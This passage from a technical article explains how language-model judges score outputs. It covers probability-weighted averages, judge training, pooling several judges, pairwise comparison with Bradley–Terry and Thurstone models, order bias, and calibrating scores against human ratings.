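Averaging has a mixed record with newer judges. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of score for six small judges, including Qwen3.5-9B and a model from the Ministral 3 family, on five different scales. The average agreed better with human ratings in most of the usable runs. But averaging made little difference in *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before scoring. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation with the reference scores rose from 0.436 to 0.437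 and Spearman's rho from 0.474 to 0.488, while Kendall's tau fell from 0.403 to 0.395, as it had for GPT-4 in the G-Eval tests. A judge that always reasons at length before it answers will probably gain little from averaging unless it is trained to keep its probabilities informative.

### Training a judge on its average score

Standard training of a judge doesn't account for how far apart scores are. If the correct score is 1, the usual loss function penalises probability on 5 the same as an equal probability on 2. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) adds a penalty for the squared gap between the judge's probability-weighted average score and the correct one, so probability on 5 is penalised much more than probability on 2. It keeps the usual loss for the explanation and the final score, so the judge also learns to write reasons.

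The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from explanations written by GPT-4, together with the correct scores. It then writes its own explanation and score for every training item, and the software replaces its scores with the correct ones. In the second stage, a fresh copy of the original model learns from this new data, so that the explanations in training resemble those the judge will later base its scores on, which will be its own and not GPT-4's.

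With Mistral 7B as the starting model, the average Pearson correlation across four test sets was 0.557 after standard training with explanations and 0.650 after the full method. Leaving out the second stage eliminated the entire gain. Training on the squared error without explanations reached 0.623. Applying the averaging formula to the untrained model without explanations gave only 0.247, so the formula can't make up for probabilities that carry little information.

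Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out different explanations and training makes the more successful ones likelier. A standard reward of 1 for the correct score and 0 for any other treats a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the answer is 5. It also gives the same reward to two explanations that both end in a 5, even if one leaves the judge 90% sure and the other 80%. Their reward uses the judge's probabilities instead:

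reward = −(ŷ − y*)² + λ log p(y*)

where ŷ is the probability-weighted score, y* is the correct score and λ sets the weight of the second term, which rewards probability on the correct score. Because the reward depends on the model's own probabilities, each training step does two things. It makes explanations that lead to good averages more likely, and it directly adjusts the score probabilities that follow a given explanation.

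In the paper's own runs with Mistral 7B, the new method reached a correlation of 0.679, against 0.632 for *TRACT*. The correlation was only 0.634 when the reward was the squared error of the single most likely score, a comparison that isolates the role of the probabilities. With Qwen3-32B, the new method reached 0.710, against 0.527 for the untrained model. The improvement over *TRACT* came from the three test sets that differed most from the training data, while results on the fourth were slightly worse.

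They also prove that reporting the mean, μ, maximizes Pearson correlation, as does reporting any aμ + b with a > 0. This is useful because correlation is computed over a whole set of scores and can't serve directly as the reward for one item. The training scores in both studies came from GPT-4, as did some of the test scores, so part of the improvement may be closer agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

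### Getting hold of the probabilities

The calculation is simple when every allowed score is a single token. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o to rate the safety and coherence of replies from 0 to 100 and reads the probability of each number directly. If "30" has a probability of 0.6 and "40" has 0.4, the score is 34.

Other models write 85 as "8" followed by "5", which makes it easy to get the average wrong. Suppose a judge gives "8" a probability of 0.55 and "7" a probability of 0.45 as the first digit. After "8" it is equally likely to write "0" or "5", and after "7" it always writes "5". The correct average is 0.275 × 80 + 0.275 × 85 + 0.45 × 75, or about 79. If the software lets the judge write "8" and averages only over the second digit, it gets 82.5 because it leaves out the 75. To get the correct average, it has to include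 every score the judge could write, weighted by the probability of its full sequence of digits.

One way to do this is to compute the model's probability for each complete number in a list. Lukasik and colleagues compared this with averaging sampled answers, using a list from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. Averaging samples gave smaller errors than using the list for all three FLAN-T5 models, and for the largest model the list also did worse than greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by mapping a wide scale to the digits 0 to 9 for training and converting the results back afterwards.

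The software also has to find the score in the judge's output, which may contain other numbers. Chiang and colleagues train their judge to end every explanation with the words "So the overall score is", so that the next token is always the score. Matching tokens by their first letters is riskier. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) found 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary that a simple rule of this kind would count as a "no", including "not" and "November". These extra tokens hardly changed the results in their tests, because the real verdict tokens had nearly all the probability.

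Commercial interfaces that return probabilities often do so only for the 20 most likely tokens. Gulati and Wunder applied this limit when recomputing the scores of judges that answer yes or no, and found practically no difference. In the worst of six tests, neither answer appeared among the top 20 for 7 of 4,883 items. The limit should affect a five-point scale almost as little. On a scale from 0 to 100, however, the interface can return probabilities for at most 20 of the 101 scores, and the software has to ignore the others.

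Some interfaces don't return probabilities. GPT-4's didn't when Liu, Iter and colleagues tested it, so they sampled 20 answers at a temperature of 1 and used each score's share of the answers as its probability. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) also uses 20 runs at a temperature of 1. With 20 samples, the estimate for the Thursday version would have a standard error of about 0.13 points. That is precise enough to distinguish it from the Friday version, which scores half a point lower. If the true gap were only 0.1 points, estimates from 20 samples of each version would be in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

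Sampling costs 20 times as much, but when the judge explains its scores, each run can follow a different line of reasoning, whereas the token probabilities from a single run reflect only one. How much this helps depends on the judge. For the Mistral model that Zhang and colleagues trained, averaging over ten explanations raised the correlation only from 0.679 to 0.681.

A cheaper substitute is to ask the judge to write down its probabilities, for instance "3: 10%, 4: 60%, 5: 30%". The judge generates these percentages as ordinary text, so they may not match the token probabilities. Camuffo and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's verdict changed with the answer format, which is a reason to check such numbers against human ratings before relying on them.

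### Pooling the probabilities of several judges

With several judges, a team can average their final scores or combine their distributions first. Liu, James and colleagues do the latter. For each allowed score s, their system multiplies the judges' probabilities together, each raised to a power:

q(s) ∝ Πⱼ pⱼ(s)^(wⱼ/T)

where pⱼ(s) is judge j's probability for the score, wⱼ is the judge's weight, and T is a temperature, set to 0.7, that sharpens the result. The system rescales the values of q to add up to 1 and then takes the mean. A small network, trained on human scores, sets the weights separately for each item by looking at the shape of the judges' distributions.

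Suppose one judge gives a plan a 0.5 probability of scoring 2 and a 0.5 probability of scoring 4, while another gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights and T = 1, the pooled probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, and the score is 3.5. Averaging the two judges' own means would give 3.4. If the second judge instead gives the 2 a probability of only 0.0001, the gap is much larger, with a pooled score of 3.98 and an average of 3.5. One very confident judge can therefore largely determine the pooled score even when another is uncertain, which helps if the confident judge is right.

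On ten combinations of dataset and scale, the system's average rank correlation with human scores was 0.383, clearly better than the 0.304 from the same pooling with equal weights. The best single judge for each combination and a pool with carefully chosen fixed weights both reached 0.341, and the system's advantage over each could be due to chance. With six more combinations added, its advantage over the best single judge was 0.039 and statistically significant, but its advantage over the fixed weights was still uncertain.

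The gains were modest for two reasons. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.78 between their errors, and pooling can't remove an error that all the judges share. Adding an unsuitable member can also make the pooled scores worse. In one test on translations, COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, reached a correlation of 0.433 on its own, but adding it to a pool of three language-model judges lowered the pool's correlation from 0.247 to 0.162.

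A comparison of different inputs to the system also weakens the claim that the whole distribution matters. The system reached 0.263 with only the printed scores, 0.310 with only the weighted averages, and 0.367 with both. Adding further summaries of the probabilities raised this to 0.378, a gain small enough to be chance. Two numbers per judge therefore provided most of the useful information in the distributions.

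### Whether the probabilities express doubt about quality

A judge's token probabilities can reflect uncertainty about a plan, but they can also reflect a tendency to produce certain numerals or the effect of the prompt's layout. When they reflect either of the latter, a weighted average of 4.2 may look more precise than a score of 4 without being more meaningful.

Gulati and Wunder's experiment is a good test of this objection because it used maths problems with known answers. Three open models answered the problems and then judged their own answers with a yes or no. Between 68% and 96% of the probabilities for "yes" were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, 68% were this extreme, although the model had got 49% of the answers wrong. If the probabilities had been accurate, a randomly chosen correct answer would have had a higher probability than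 a randomly chosen wrong answer well over 90% of the time. This happened only 70% of the time, so the probabilities greatly overstated the judge's certainty.

Even so, the probabilities ranked items better than the plain verdicts did. On school-level word problems, Qwen2.5 7B's verdicts put 58% of such pairs in the right order, counting a tie as half, while its probabilities did so for 87%. The improvement was at least 14 percentage points in all six combinations of model and dataset. A "yes" with a probability of 0.999 and a "yes" with 0.98 are the same verdict, but the second was more likely to be a mistake. This supports using the probabilities to rank items, even though they can't be read as the actual chances of being right.

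The probabilities also leave out some of what the model has computed. Gulati and Wunder trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations from when it was judging. When only 5% of the answers could be reviewed, the classifier found more of the errors than the probabilities did in all six combinations, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. The classifier needs access to the model's internals and answers already marked right or wrong, and it was less accurate on a different dataset.

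Changing the temperature alone can also change which plan has the higher average. Suppose a judge gives one plan a 3 with probability 1, and gives another a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4. The second plan averages 2.8, so it ranks below the first. Halving the temperature raises the probability of the 4 to 0.69 and the average to 3.08, which puts the second plan ahead. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, while Lukasik and colleagues reweighted their samples to imitate a temperature of 0.25. The formula for the average doesn't determine which temperature is right, but a team can choose the one that best matches a set of human ratings. Anyone publishing judge scores should state the temperature as well as the details that Liu, James and colleagues recommend reporting: the scale, the rule for extracting the score and whether any averages came from token probabilities.

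## The case for comparing pairs and fitting a scale

To give a plan a 4, a judge needs some idea of what separates a 4 from a 3, and it has to apply the same standard to every plan. Advocates of pairwise comparison avoid both requirements by asking the judge only which of two plans is better.

People who run taste tests or mark essays have long worked this way. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, observes that tasters judge flavours or smells more easily when they have only a few samples at once. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) cites Pollitt, an educational assessment researcher, for the view that comparing simplifies the marker's task and makes decisions more consistent. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) argues that a new model version or prompt may shift all of a language-model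 judge's scores but should disturb its comparisons less, provided the judge's preferences are reasonably consistent.

*Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on climate reports by European companies. GPT-4o-mini either rated a report from 1 to 5, with the software averaging over the score probabilities, or compared it with 24 randomly chosen others, with the expected share of wins as its score. The study measured how well the scores separated companies on an official list of environmental leaders from the rest. The best comparison prompt reached 0.486 and the best rating prompt 0.461 on a measure of how little the two groups' scores overlapped. Ratings were slightly ahead, at 0.460 to 0.451, on how well a single cut-off could separate the groups. Comparisons had a large lead, 0.315 to 0.184, only on the distance between the groups relative to the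 length of the scale. Much of that lead probably arose because ratings bunched near whole numbers while win rates spread across the range. Comparing gave finer scores but took 24 times as many calls, and it was hardly better at telling leaders from the rest.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how choices can reveal distances. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting on several occasions may not always prefer the same one. Thurstone's explanation was that the apparent quality of each sample varies around a typical value. If the typical values are far apart, the better sample nearly always wins. If they are close, the variation often reverses the order. The share of wins therefore depends on the distance between the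 samples relative to the variation:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two samples on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their apparent quality, and r is the correlation between their apparent qualities within a comparison. x₁₂ is the standard normal z-score for the observed share of wins, so a share of 50% gives 0 and a share of 84% gives about 1.

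Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing that makes variation in apparent quality normally distributed, so he did not claim the normal distribution as a discovery. He proposed checking whether positions on the scale stay the same when different samples define them.

Because every pair could have its own correlation, the full equation has more unknowns than the data can settle. Thurstone therefore described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. The simplest, Case V, sets r to 0 and gives every sample the same standard deviation, which becomes the unit of the scale:

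S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂

Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse scaling. In an example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, sample B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, yet one gap is one and a half times as large as the other because the samples' apparent quality varies by different amounts. A judge's assessments of a vague plan might likewise vary widely from run to run while its assessments of a detailed plan stay the same, and Case V would ignore that difference.

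Researchers still use Thurstone's model. For instance, *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) fits it to language models' own preferences among 500 items, following the 2025 paper *Utility Engineering*.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Bradley and Terry proposed a simpler formula in 1952. Each item has a positive worth π, and the probability that item i beats item j is

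P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

According to Bradley, the mathematician Zermelo seems to have proposed the same model for chess in 1929. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) gives a formal reason for the model's popularity: under plausible constraints, it is the simplest model of paired comparisons by an explicit measure of simplicity.

Taking logarithms turns worths into positions on a line. With s = log π,

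P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

so only the difference between two positions matters. Turning the formula around gives the gap for any observed probability p:

sᵢ − sⱼ = log(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the clinic's judge prefers plan B to plan A in 73% of comparisons, and A to plan C in 73%. Each gap is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1 unit. B is therefore about 2 units above C, and the model predicts that B will win 88% of their comparisons. Thurstone's Case V predicts 89% from the same data. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice.

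If the judge instead prefers plan B to plan C only 60% of the time, that result implies a gap of 0.4 units between them, while the other two results imply a gap of 2. No three positions on a line can fit all three results. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit places neighbouring plans 0.46 units apart. It predicts 61% for B against A and for A against C, and 72% for B against C. Each prediction is off by 12 percentage points.

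A miss of this size could be chance if the judge made only a few comparisons. Bradley gives a test that squares each miss and scales it by the number of comparisons:

X² = Σ n (p − p̂)² / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

where p is the observed share of wins, p̂ is the model's prediction, n is the number of comparisons of the pair, and the sum runs over the pairs. Ten comparisons per pair give a value of 1.8, well below 3.84, the usual 5% cut-off for three items. With 100 per pair, the value is 18, and the manager should conclude that a single scale doesn't describe this judge's preferences.

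In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fits. When it doesn't, one item often has a characteristic that the others lack. For example, plan C spares the clinic's staff a week of evening work, which may influence the judge more when plan C is compared with plan B than with plan A.

### Running the comparisons

The judge should see each pair in both orders, because many judges favour an answer because of its position. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs. The verdicts from the two orders were inconsistent for 25.3% of the pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B.

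If a judge chooses plan B with probability 0.86 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, the software can average the two to get 0.73. Averaging the log odds instead gives 0.75 and removes the bias completely if coming first always adds the same amount to the log odds. *OpenDeepThink* (2026), a system that ranks candidate solutions to problems, shows the judge each pair once, in random order. This takes half as many calls as showing both orders, and neither candidate has an advantage on average, but the position bias remains in the data as noise.

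The probabilities can come from the tokens for the two options or from repeated samples. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry fit that uses these probabilities instead of wins and losses, so a narrow preference counts for less than a strong one.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used the same kind of information to train Anthropic's chat models. A feedback model compared two replies against a written principle, for example by choosing the less harmful one. The researchers rescaled its probabilities for the two options to add up to 1 and used them as soft labels to train a preference model, which could then score single replies. Soft labels worked much better than hard labels of 0 and 1. When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, however, it settled on one option and its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, much as written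 explanations narrowed the score distributions in the study by Wang and colleagues. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more.

On the Bradley–Terry scale, a probability of 0.98 corresponds to a gap of 3.9 units. Clamping it to 0.60 reduces the gap to 0.4, and a probability of 0.70 clamped the same way gives the same gap. The clamped labels still record which reply won, but almost nothing about the margin. Clamping is sensible when the margins are unreliable and the aim is training, but it would defeat the purpose of a scale meant to measure how much better one plan is than another.

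The software then looks for the positions that make the observed choices most likely. Bradley's procedure starts with equal worths and repeatedly applies

new πᵢ = wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

where wᵢ is item i's total number of wins and nᵢⱼ is the number of times it met item j. After each round the software rescales the worths to add up to 1. About ten rounds are usually enough for four-decimal accuracy.

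Bradley illustrates this with a taste test of four versions of a product. The last column of the table shows the logarithms of the fitted worths, shifted to average zero.

| Product | Wins | Comparisons | Win rate | Fitted worth | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 251 | 26% | 0.108 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 205 | 261 | 79% | 0.519 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 56 | 117 | 48% | 0.229 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 45 | 115 | 39% | 0.143 | −0.37 |

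Product 1 has more wins than products 3 and 4 but comes last. It took part in about twice as many comparisons, and 140 of them were against product 2, the strongest. The tasters never compared products 3 and 4 with each other, yet the model predicts that product 3 would win 62% of the time.

The team can use predictions like this one to check the scale directly. It leaves some pairs out of the fit, predicts their results, and compares the predictions with the judge's choices. It should leave out every comparison of each pair it tests, in both orders. If some repeats stay in, the fit already contains that pair's result, and the check mostly measures noise.

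A team could also use win rates instead of fitting a Bradley–Terry model. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Liusie, Raina and colleagues in which the two methods performed almost identically when the judge compared every pair. When the judge compared only some of the pairs, Bradley–Terry had a small but consistent advantage. This is to be expected, since a win rate doesn't account for how strong an item's opponents were.

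### Choosing which pairs to compare

Comparing all n items with each other takes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of items roughly quadruples the number of pairs. For 1,000 items, there are 499,500 pairs, or almost a million calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) compares every pair in both orders, which is practical for ranking a handful of AI systems.

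For larger sets, a random sample of pairs is often enough. *OpenDeepThink* compares each candidate with four random others. At that rate, 100 items need 200 pairs instead of all 4,950. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a set of 13,952 comparisons among 1,271 arguments, so each argument appears about 22 times.

Any sample of pairs has to link all the items. If the judge compares the clinic's plans only with each other and another clinic's plans only with each other, the data contain no information about how the two groups compare. Bradley calls a design connected when no such split exists.

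Adaptive selection uses earlier answers to decide which pair to compare next. The software fits a rough scale to a first batch of comparisons, asks the judge about pairs whose results it can't yet predict, and fits the scale again. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information one comparison provides about the gap between two items' scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first item wins. This is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.01 for a pair in which one side wins 99% of the time, so the even match is about 25 times as informative.

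New items also need fewer comparisons. To place a new plan among 100 ranked ones, the software can compare it with the middle plan, then with the middle of the better or worse half, and so on. Seven comparisons are enough if every answer is right, but a wrong answer early on sends the new plan to the wrong part of the ranking. Adaptive selection in general also relies heavily on close pairs, for which judges are least consistent.

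### What the fitted scale lacks

The fitted scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every position changes none of the predictions. Thurstone uses one of the samples as the origin, while *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* sets the average position to zero. A plan with a position of 0.9 is therefore better than most of its competitors, but all the plans may be bad. The clinic's manager could supply a meaningful zero by writing a plan that she would barely accept and adding it to the comparisons.

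Positions also depend on which items are in the set. Chuang and colleagues point out that the typical company will always have a win rate of 50%, so a company that doesn't improve will score lower as others do. When the model fits imperfectly, even the gap between two items can change. Plans B and A are 1 unit apart if the judge compares only those two. Adding plan C, with the conflicting 60% result, shrinks their fitted gap to 0.46, although the judge still prefers B to A just as often.

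In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone calls his unit of measurement "frankly subjective" because it comes from the observer's own inconsistency. A more consistent judge produces larger gaps between the same plans. Lowering the temperature also widens the gaps, and halving it doubles them when the verdict is a single token. A difference between two judges' gaps may therefore reflect a difference in their consistency.

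If one item always wins, the fitted gap between it and the others has no upper limit. If plan B wins all ten of its comparisons with plan C, the probability of that result is 0.28 with a gap of 2 units, 0.94 with a gap of 5, and 0.9995 with a gap of 10, and a larger gap always fits better. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes the general problem, in which the ratios between the fitted worths may be infinite or several answers may fit equally well.

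A common remedy, called smoothing, adds imaginary results to the data. With one extra win for each side, plan B has 11 wins out of 12 and the gap is 2.4. The same rule applied to 100 wins out of 100 gives a gap of 4.6. The gap between an unbeaten plan and the rest therefore depends on the smoothing rule and the number of comparisons as well as on the plan's quality. This doesn't harm the ranking, but it makes differences in score least trustworthy at the top and bottom of the scale.

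### Order-dependent and circular judgments

The quality of a scale depends on the quality of the choices used to fit it. Feng and colleagues built a test called Sage that measures how consistent a judge's choices are without using human ratings. It has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts, and can declare a tie.

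One measure is the share of pairs for which the second verdict does not mirror the first. The other is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. This second measure also detects circular (intransitive) judgments, such as B beating A, A beating C and C beating B.

In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they are close in quality. The table shows results for five of the thirteen judges and for people.

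| Judge | Order-dependent pairs, easy | Order-dependent pairs, hard | Verdicts to change, easy | Verdicts to change, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 2.50 | 7.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.24 | 6.52 |

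The hard version resembles much of model training, as well as the clinic's problem, where one assistant drafts all the plans. Even the most consistent judge contradicted itself on a quarter of those pairs. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may do better.

Almost all of the inconsistency comes from the order in which the two answers are shown. Each order-dependent pair requires at least one change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard items, such pairs account for at least 3.75 of the 4.08 changes per question, leaving at most 0.33 for everything else, including circles that persist in both orders. The same limit for GPT-5-Chat is 0.16. Swapping the order therefore reveals most of the inconsistency, and circles that persist seem to be a minor problem for these judges. But a pair whose winner depends on the order provides little information about which answer is better, so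 a team that ranks similar answers should expect many of its comparisons to be uninformative.

The human figures are not directly comparable, because Feng and colleagues had different people judge the two orders. Disagreement between people therefore counts as inconsistency. Deciding which of two items is better is also not always easy. The 20 graduate students took an average of 10.4 minutes per hard comparison and 7.3 minutes per easy one.

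Consistent judges also tended to be accurate. Across the thirteen models, the rank correlation between order-dependence and error rate on questions with known preferences was 0.89. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would score perfectly on both Sage measures.

Changing the temperature had almost no effect on order dependence. Feng and colleagues ran two Qwen3 models at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. On hard items, the share of order-dependent pairs stayed between 37.8% and 37.9% for the 4B model and between 40.5% and 41.5% for the 30B model. The shares on easy items were nearly as stable. For these two models, a lower temperature would make the verdicts more repeatable but no less dependent on order.

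Asking judges for an explanation had mixed effects. When judges weren't asked for one, the share of hard pairs whose verdict depended on presentation order rose from 41.3% to 64.9% for Qwen3-30B but fell from 46.7% to 34.9% for DeepSeek-V3.

A written rubric helped more predictably. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges changed their criteria from one pair to the next, so they had the judge write a rubric once for each question and apply it to every pair. Order-dependence fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change fell by 11.0%. Judges that compare pairs may not need a definition of each score, but they still benefit from fixed criteria.

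## The case for correcting scores against human ratings

Supporters of calibration treat a judge's raw score as an instrument reading. An 8 from one judge may correspond to a 6 from the people whose opinion counts, and the way to find out is to have those people rate some of the same items. Software then fits a map from raw scores to human ratings on this labelled set and applies it to every new score. The judge, the prompt and the rubric stay as they are. (Putting the rated items in the prompt as reference examples is a different remedy, because it changes how the judge scores.)

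Most of the judges Lyu and Thompson tested ordered responses reasonably well but differed widely in how many they rated acceptable. When a judge's order is good and only its scale is off, correcting its scores with a few dozen human ratings may cost much less than using a better judge.

### Four kinds of map

Suppose the clinic's judge now scores plans from 0 to 10. On the labelled set, its scores average 8.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The manager and her colleagues give the same plans an average of 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Compared with the human ratings, the judge's scores are too high on average and vary too little.

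The simplest map matches the mean and spread. It measures how many standard deviations a raw score lies above the judge's average and puts the corrected score the same number above the human average:

corrected = 6.5 + 1.5 × (raw − 8.0) / 0.5

A raw 8.5 is one standard deviation above the judge's average, so it becomes 8.0. A raw 8.0 becomes 6.5 and a raw 7.0 becomes 3.5. A raw 9.5 would become 11, so the software has to cap the result at 10.

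Linear regression also fits a straight line, but it picks the line with the smallest squared error on the labelled set. This multiplies the slope by r, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings:

corrected = 6.5 + r × 1.5 × (raw − 8.0) / 0.5

If r is 0.5, a raw score of 8.5 becomes only 7.25. The mapping is more conservative because a high score from an unreliable judge is partly noise. The drawback is that the corrected scores have a standard deviation of 0.75, half that of the human ratings.

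The choice between matching and regression depends on what the scores are for. If human ratings have a standard deviation of s, the expected squared error is 2s²(1 − r) after matching and s²(1 − r²) after regression. For the clinic, these errors are 2.25 and 1.69. Giving every plan the average human rating of 6.5 would also have an error of 2.25. Matching gives the right overall distribution, but when the correlation is below 0.5, it predicts individual plans' ratings less accurately than the average does.

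Isotonic regression fits a map that never decreases, which doesn't have to be a straight line. Suppose plans with raw scores of 7.5, 8.0, 8.5 and 9.0 have average human ratings of 5, 7, 6 and 8, with the same number of plans at each score. The 7 and the 6 are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving corrected scores of 5, 6.5, 6.5 and 8. The map can fit a curved relationship between the judge's scores and human ratings, but here it no longer distinguishes plans that the judge scored 8.0 from those it scored 8.5.

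Quantile matching looks at each score's position in the distribution. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, write it as

corrected = F_H⁻¹(F_J(raw))

where F_J gives the share of the judge's scores at or below the raw score, and F_H⁻¹ turns that share back into a human rating. If the judge's scores follow a bell curve, about 84% of them are at or below 8.5. If the human ratings do too, 84% of them are at or below 8.0, so the result is the same as matching the mean and spread. The two methods differ when the distributions have different shapes, because quantile matching can stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another.

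### What a map can and cannot repair

All four maps correct the judge's severity, which matters most for thresholds. Suppose the manager wants to accept any plan that people would rate 7 or higher. A cut-off at a raw score of 7 would let through nearly every plan, because that is two standard deviations below the judge's average. Under the matching formula, a human rating of 7 corresponds to a raw score of 8.17, so a team that only needs a pass or fail can move the cut-off there instead of correcting every score.

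A strictly increasing map can't fix a wrong ranking. If the judge gives plan A an 8.5 and plan B an 8.0 but people prefer plan B, plan A still scores higher after correction. Isotonic regression and quantile matching can make the two scores equal but can't reverse their order. Subasic and colleagues tested 17 correction methods on five datasets with five-point scales, and the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction.

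A map that keeps single items in order can still change the ranking of averages. Suppose one assistant's two plans get raw scores of 7 and 9 and another's both get 8, so each assistant averages 8. A curved map that turns 7, 8 and 9 into 3, 6 and 7 puts the second assistant ahead, 6 to 5. A map can also change the ranking of single items if it uses more than the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) presents a version of isotonic regression that also takes response length into account. A long answer and a short one with the same raw score can then get different corrected scores, which helps if the judge favours length.

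Matching the judge's scores to the human ratings by mean and spread, or by quantiles, ignores which rating belongs to which item. A judge that scored at random would therefore come out with the right average and spread and a convincing range of scores. A team should check the correlation on the labelled set before it trusts the corrected scores. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommends watching the regression slope and investigating the judge's prompt if the slope may well be below 0.3. However, the slope also depends on the two spreads, so the correlation is safer to watch.

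Correcting the average can also shrink the differences between scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' diagnoses with those of specialist panels at a public hospital in Johannesburg. A jury of three language models scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 on accuracy, reasoning, safety and the quality of the alternatives it listed. The jury was about one point stricter than the panels. Bassett and colleagues used 330 panel scores to fit a separate isotonic map for each jury member and each type of score. This removed the average offset, but it also reduced the difference between the best and worst average scores from 29% to 13%.

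They attribute this to the ceiling. The maps raised all the scores, but none could go above 5, so the best diagnoses had the least room to rise. Shrinkage probably contributed too, because isotonic regression, like linear regression, predicts the average human rating for each raw score. The narrower range may still be closer to the scores the panels would have given, but with 300 panel scores spread over 23 models, there are too few per model (about 13) to tell.

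### How many human ratings it takes

Estimating the judge's average offset takes few ratings. In the clinic's example, if human ratings and judge scores have a correlation of 0.5, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The standard error of the average gap is then 0.23 points with 32 labelled plans and 0.13 with 100. More complicated maps from judge scores to human ratings need more labelled plans because they have more parameters to estimate.

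Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, measured the effect of the labelled set's size. They used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who had answered survey questions about how well the conversation went. Judges scored each conversation from 0 to 10. The study compared the distributions of judge scores and human ratings using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one set of scores would have to move to match the other.

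Without correction, the average distance was 0.70. Matching the mean and spread on randomly chosen conversations reduced it to 0.64 with 8 labels, 0.51 with 32 and 0.45 with 128. Using a set of 32 chosen to work well for other judges reduced it to 0.48. Züfle and colleagues published a fixed set of 32 and recommend running every new judge on it, then matching the mean and spread. Ordinary regression on 32 random conversations raised the distance from 0.70 to 0.77, probably because the judges' weak correlation with human ratings made the regression shrink the scores too much.

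The recommendation suits the paper's aim of putting different judges on a common scale, but it doesn't make the score of a single conversation trustworthy. The highest rank correlation between a judge's scores and the participants' ratings was 0.32. If the Pearson correlation is similar, matched scores have a larger squared error than giving every conversation the average rating.

Subasic and colleagues at the freelance marketplace Upwork also found that most of the benefit comes from the early ratings. For methods that fit the whole labelled set at once, using ten times as many labels cut the average error by only 4.3%. For methods that update after each new rating or small batch, stopping at 200 ratings typically left the error 5% to 6% above the run's lowest, and stopping at 100 left it about 9% above. Both fixed limits worked better than rules meant to detect when the error had stopped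 falling.

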